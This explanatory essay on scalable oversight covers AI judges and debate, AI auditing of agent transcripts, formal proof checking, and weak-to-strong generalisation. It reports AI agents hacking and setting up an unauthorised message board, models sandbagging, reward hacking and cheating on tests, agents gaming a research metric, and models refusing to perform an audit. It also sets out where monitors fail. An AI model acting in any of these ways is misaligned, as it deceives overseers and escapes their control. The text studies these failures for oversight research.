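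The weight of each piece depends on all the earlier ones, so someone who sees only the fifth piece can't supply the fifth factor, however carefully they examine that piece.

Suppose the bus report also finds that pupils arrived on time more often and missed fewer exams. Three people each check one finding, and each reasonably concludes that it multiplies the odds that the scheme worked by four. If the odds started even, the three findings together would raise them to 64 to 1, or a 98% chance that the scheme worked. But if all three findings come from the same registers, and the schools changed how they counted pupils in them, the second and third may add nothing. The odds would then be 4 to 1, or 80%, and lower still once someone notices the change in counting.

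A fourth person could look for such connections, but groups of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them appear related. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace many studies with a few new, highly informative ones that people can examine properly. They would score the new studies by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. This would leave fewer connections to trace, but if the original studies shared a mistake, new studies that reproduced it would score well.

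### AI judges in place of people

Critiques and debates still take a person's time. Developers can avoid this by letting a model give the verdict too, as in AI feedback and when a model grades answers with a rubric. AI judges are fast and cheap, and according to a 2023 study that Elasky and colleagues cite, strong ones agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. The same study found that they tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. Human judges also favour longer answers, but an AI judge's preference for its own writing is a new bias. Any such bias affects every comparison the judge makes.

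Debate can also have a different effect when the judge is an AI instead of a person. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges that had not been assigned any beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 47.5%. Evidence that debate helps people is therefore weak evidence that it will help a model that replaces them.

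Panels of AI judges had a different problem, because judges who were right sometimes gave in to a majority that was wrong. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them discuss the debate in groups of three. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% of those in the majority, and minority judges who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, minority judges who were right gave in less often than those who were wrong, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Enlarging the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference, so a developer would do better to vary the models than to add copies of one.

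Someone still has to check the AI judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, and whether the judge checks the claims it is given, before relying on the pair. These measurements, like tests of human judges, require problems with known answers.

### Who reads the auditor's work?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to rely on AI to read the evidence when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents, in 2026. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up without permission. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of this material.

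People could not have read all the transcripts. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, they contained about a billion words. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take 65,000 hours and cost about $7 million at $110 an hour. The AI readers were much cheaper, but METR warned that they were "often-unreliable" and might have made errors that nobody caught. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR also acknowledged that its investigation would not have been robust if the AI readers had been deceptive.

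Hall and Thompson then measured how well models audit other models. They tested older auditors and newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on a METR collection of transcripts that people had labelled. With the auditors set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging was artificial: researchers had told the models to do badly, then edited the instruction out of the models' reasoning. The auditors might do better or worse on a model that sandbags without being told to. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the audit.

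A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but misbehaviour may be much rarer than that. If a share $\pi$ of transcripts contain misbehaviour, the auditor catches a share $s$ of those, and it raises false alarms on a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

If 1% of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, an auditor with a detection rate of $s = 0.8$ and a false-positive rate of $f = 0.05$ catches 800 cases, misses 200 and raises 4,950 false alarms, so only 14% of its alarms are real. If 0.1% of the transcripts contain sandbagging, fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. Someone has to examine thousands of flagged transcripts to find the real cases, and making the auditor more sensitive adds false alarms.

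Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate doesn't require anyone to sort the real alarms from the false ones. If the auditor flags a share $a$ of all transcripts, then

$$\pi = \frac{a - f}{s - f}.$$

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, and adjusting for its error rates correctly gives 1% sandbagging. But this estimate depends heavily on those rates. If the auditor's real false alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the same 5.75% would mean 2.3% of transcripts contained sandbagging. People therefore have to check a sample of the auditor's verdicts, and recheck as models and tasks change. Hall and Thompson have also begun to study whether a model judges other models from the same company fairly.

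An auditor would be easier to trust if people could test its answers. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans an assistant that turns a question about a model into a short program. To look for sandbagging, for example, the program would give the model the same tasks with and without a label marking them as a safety test, and compare the quality of its answers. Anyone could rerun the program, but in Steinhardt's example one model writes the tasks and another rates the answers, so rerunning it would not reveal a bias in the rater. The project is still a plan, and there are no results yet on whether such an assistant works.

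### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026 with Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate and now chief scientist at Resolution. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by stating beliefs the other might reject, while the listener raised a hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superhuman AI to be beyond current human institutions or any similar to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

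Though optimistic, Irving has argued in print, as one of Bowkis's co-authors, that no current method combines correlated evidence satisfactorily. In an online comment, he also wrote that experiments since the first debate trials had been too weak to detect the problem of obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more experiments with human participants, and for collections of questions designed to reveal the problem.

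Such experiments could count for or against his approach. If people regularly accepted long arguments with a hidden error, even when a capable opponent objected, debate would look much less promising. Success would do less to answer Yudkowsky, whose claim is about institutions. If a method works in a trial, companies still have to adopt it in time, pay for it and act on verdicts they don't like.

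Paul Christiano, who also helped invent debate, seems to hold a position between the two. According to the summary of a November 2026 interview in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves.

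## Which difficult tasks can be checked without human judgement?

With critiques, debates and AI auditors, a person or a model still decides what is right. For some difficult tasks, an ordinary computer program can check the answer instead. It can run code against tests, compare a numerical answer with the known one, or confirm that each line of a proof follows from the lines before it. Developers now use checks like these to provide verifiable rewards in training.

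### Learning from a check

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, describe the usual procedure. The policy writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the check gives each answer $k$ a reward $R_k$. Training then compares each reward with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Answers with a positive $A_k$ become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Suppose the policy answers the birthday question eight times, with 23 twice and 183 six times. Each answer of 23 gets a reward of 1, and each answer of 183 gets 0, even with the friendly explanation. $A_k$ is then about 1.73 for 23 and −0.58 for 183.

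If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. A policy that solves a problem with probability $p$ produces at least one right answer in a group of $G$ with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^G.$$

If each answer independently has probability $p$ of being correct, the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct is 83% when $p$ is 20%, but only 8% when $p$ is 1%. The policy therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably.

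Under RLHF, a brilliant answer gets a high score only if the judges recognise it. A proof checker applies the same simple rules to every line, so it accepts a valid proof even if nobody alive could have found it. A policy trained with a proof checker can therefore keep improving after it has surpassed everyone who might have graded its work. If judges favour convincing errors, training eventually replaces right answers with them, but a checker that always rejects these errors never rewards the policy for making them.

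### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language for *formal proofs*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines these as proofs checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

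It fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Someone who read a line every three seconds would need about seven years of full-time work to reach the end. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

Volunteers divided the question into four parts and confirmed that the formal statement of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is right, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the one in Mathlib, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of these checkers went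 through 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results without finding an error.

Human judgement was essential only for the first part, and people had done this long before. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement. Nobody could have tailored it to a proof, because no proof existed yet.

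People accepted the proof before they could explain it. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long, but it only reduced the argument's main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. By 25 November, a group at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the formal proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed the checks.

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and some people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing the required proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and volunteers used it on the Riemann proof.

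### Proving the wrong theorem

A valid proof is of little use if it proves something other than what people wanted to know. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns the equation

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

and states that it has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean, using Lean's natural numbers. Those include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so his statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

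A specialist spots that mistake at once, but longer statements are harder to read. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To understand the formal statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that an AI wrote. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because an error in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

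Sometimes the formal theorem is a lesser result than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could assume that it did.

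OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory shows how much work it can take to check a proof's statement. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that a quantum version of it exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were checking whether its definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). There was also an informal version to consider, which *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) puts at 1,147 pages.

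By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that OpenAI's initial theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier research the construction relies on. A proof checker would have missed both problems because it has no information about what the physicists meant or whose ideas the proof used.

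The Riemann proof needed less human judgement because mathematicians had agreed on the statement in advance. For Yang–Mills, the experts had to decide what would count as success while looking at a finished attempt. Even so, people can judge a statement and its definitions, and this takes far less work than judging every step of the proof.

### Passing the test without doing the job

Unlike a formal proof, which covers every case, a test suite covers only the cases that somebody chose. A program that fails on 1% of possible inputs passes 100 randomly chosen tests with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Training rewards the policy that wrote the program whenever it passes, and a policy with access to the tests may earn even more reward by writing code that detects them and returns the expected results.

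Impossible tasks expose this kind of cheating, because an honest attempt can't pass. The 45% cheating rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.7, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, comes from such tasks. The rate may be much lower on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed. But developers don't always know which of their tasks are impossible, and a model that successfully cheats on an impossible task during training earns the full reward.

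Code can also pass the tests honestly and still be rejected by the people who maintain the project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review code that AI agents had written to fix real problems in those projects. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Some solutions broke other parts of the program, and others were badly written. The agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments, as human contributors normally can, so some of the rejected work may have needed only small repairs.

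Automatic checks can also reject programs that work. The METR study used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI has since stopped using. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working programs, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu. One of OpenAI's models had repeatedly failed these 138 tasks, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower.

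Physics benchmarks had similar problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's official scores were 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, and 47% on the physics questions in another test. Physicists at Yale re-graded the leading benchmarks, and *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reported that the evaluations were broken and that the best models had nearly reached the maximum score. A mistake in an answer key has the same effect as a systematic error by human judges. If developers train a model on the key, it learns to repeat the mistake.

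### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In one example from Lu and colleagues, a model had to count the horses in a photograph. It missed a horse on the far left, counted one that didn't exist behind a fence, and so reached the correct total of four. Checking only the final answer would mark this response as correct.

Lu and colleagues estimated how often a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning while they trained it on image questions, many of them mathematical. They gave the model that acted as judge a full worked solution to each question, so it could compare the reasoning as well as the answer. They identified 20,600 such responses out of about 230,000, or 8.9%. People checked 1,000 of the flagged responses and agreed with the models on 95.8% of them.

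The share would be higher among rewarded responses. About 49% of all responses passed the stricter check. If all of those had the right final answer, a check on answers alone would have rewarded about 58% of all responses, and roughly 15% of those rewarded responses would have had faulty reasoning.

Seeing only the correct final answer barely helped the AI judges. The smaller of two judges rejected 46% of a set of these faulty responses when given no reference, 50% when given the correct answer, and 82% when given a full solution. The comparison is somewhat circular, because judges with access to full solutions had selected the faulty responses. But people had confirmed that most of a sample were faulty, so the judges without solutions were evidently missing many real errors.

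Faulty reasoning in the training data did modest damage to the model. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it on data in which 30% of the examples had faulty reasoning, it scored 61.3% on one set of mathematics problems, compared with 63.1% after training on clean data. The faulty examples made no real difference on a test of reading high-resolution images. Such errors matter more when somebody intends to rely on the reasoning, as with a medical diagnosis or a safety argument.

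Judging reasoning against a worked solution also requires someone to have solved the problem. In *ContextRL*, models wrote the solutions. An open research question has no worked solution, but a proof checker can check the reasoning without one if the reasoning is formal.

### How long until the answer arrives?

Tasks differ in whether anything can settle them, and in how long that takes:

| Task | What could settle it | When | What that leaves out |
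|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Minutes to days | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| Program | A test suite | Seconds to hours | Untested inputs, readable code |
| Forecast | The event | Days to decades | Whether the forecaster was lucky |
| Scientific hypothesis | An experiment | Days to decades | Whether the experiment measured the right thing |
| Company strategy | Later results | Years | What another strategy would have achieved |
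| Ethical advice | Nothing that everyone accepts | Never cleanly | Most of what matters |
| Claim that an AI is safe | A failure can refute it | Perhaps too late | Dangers that haven't yet appeared |

Physics problems alone cover much of this range. The physicist Suvrat Raju asked colleagues for unpublished research results, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The problems typically take leading physicists about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them, according to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, or 49 out of 50, according to Huxiu. In several cases where the model disagreed with the answer key, the physicist who had supplied the problem found a small mistake in the key. But in quantum gravity, a model can write a consistent theory that nobody can test, because the machines needed to observe the relevant effects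 are far beyond present technology, as the same Huxiu article explains.

Office work also combines parts that software can check with parts that need human judgement. Companies that sell training tasks to AI developers supply a simulated workplace and a program that scores the result. The program can confirm that a model entered the right amounts from a set of invoices. When the task is to send an email, Huxiu points out that a record marked "sent" isn't enough, because the message may have gone to the wrong person or lost its attachment. If a manager asks the model to arrange a visit to Shanghai next week, software can check the dates, but whether the trip was well planned depends partly on the manager's opinion.

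When the correct answer only becomes known later, waiting for it slows training. In the earlier example of selection by approval, accuracy peaked after three rounds of training. If each round had to wait six months to check the model's forecasts, three rounds would take a year and a half, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

We also learn little about a forecaster's skill from a single forecast. Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, $(f - o)^2$, where $f$ is the forecast probability, $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster's advantage averages only 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after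 about 340 independent questions, but many strategic decisions happen only once.

Developers can avoid the wait by asking about events that happened after the model's training data ends. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar approach for research, using finished projects that the model can't have read about. This works only for questions whose answers are already known, and only if no hint of the outcome has leaked into the training data.

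Waiting for outcomes may not help at all with checking claims about safety. If an AI system has handled $n$ independent, representative situations without a serious failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such situations. A system that behaves well in tests but differently in some rare, high-stakes case could pass all of them, because the tests would not have been representative.

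### From tasks people can check to tasks they can't

Developers may not need to check the hardest work if a model can learn what good work is from easier cases. Researchers study two versions of this idea. In *easy-to-hard generalisation*, people train a model on tasks they can judge reliably, then use it on tasks they can't. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weak supervisor labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trained on those labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

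Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI made the second idea measurable in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used small models in place of human supervisors and much larger models as students. Let $W$ be the weak supervisor's accuracy, $S$ the accuracy of the strong model after training on the supervisor's labels, and $C$ the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* is

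$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the student with correct labels 90%, the PGR is 50%.

On language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model about as able as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues encouraged it to stay confident in its own answers where it disagreed with the supervisor. This works because a large model has already learned a lot from its general training, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. The method did worst on the task closest to RLHF, which was predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, as a reward model does. On that task, the model typically recovered only about 10% of the gap without the added encouragement.

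The kind of mistake a supervisor makes also affects what a student learns. If the mistakes look random, the student can hardly learn them, and "give the right answer" is the simplest rule that fits most of the labels. But if the supervisor always falls for puzzles like the birthday question, "give the answer that a hurried person would find natural" fits the labels better, and a sufficiently capable student may learn that rule instead. Burns and colleagues worried that human errors would be especially easy for future models to imitate, because those models would be trained on so much human writing.

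Easy-to-hard training avoids wrong labels, since people judge the easy tasks correctly. But on those tasks the right answer is also the one people approve of, so a model that learned to give right answers and a model that learned to give approved answers would fit the training data equally well. The two would answer differently only on the hard tasks, where nobody can correct them.

Experiments on ordinary questions have given conflicting results. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked questions by how thousands of models had performed on them, rather than by human opinions of difficulty, and found that training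 on easy questions didn't consistently improve results across the full range of difficulty.

In 2026 Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. According to its *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on known weak-to-strong methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings, reached 97% after about 800 hours of combined work. Their best method scored 94% on new mathematics problems and 47% on programming. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model with its real training system.

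Some of the agents also gamed the measure. Because the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, one agent had the strong model pick that answer without using the weak supervisor. The researchers caught this because they knew what the experiment was supposed to test. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start inventing their own measures, whose flaws may be harder for people to see.

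The agents could make such fast progress because a computer can calculate PGR if it has the correct answers to the test questions. Both $S$ and $C$ are accuracies on the task that matters, so nobody can calculate either one if nobody can tell good work from bad on that task. A PGR of 97% on other tasks is then only indirect evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues explain the difficulty by distinguishing a *true task* from a *training proxy*. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. A developer can't easily score such designs, so they train an agent on a proxy that is easy to score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. This may teach the agent a lot about how models behave. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the experiments the agent proposes may have the same weakness.

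Some people expect that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to the rest without any special method. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for this view. Models do write well, although no program can verify good writing. But Bowkis and colleagues consider writing easy to judge, so they think models more likely learned it from feedback on writing itself, or on something similar. Their success at writing is therefore little evidence of how they will do on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

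They see two ways to find out whether a proxy works. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the result, which they don't yet have, or they could get better at judging the true task, which is the problem of scalable oversight. In the meantime, they can test methods in sandwiching trials or on finished research that the model hasn't seen. A method that fails these tests is unlikely to work on harder problems, but passing shows only that it works on problems people were able to solve.
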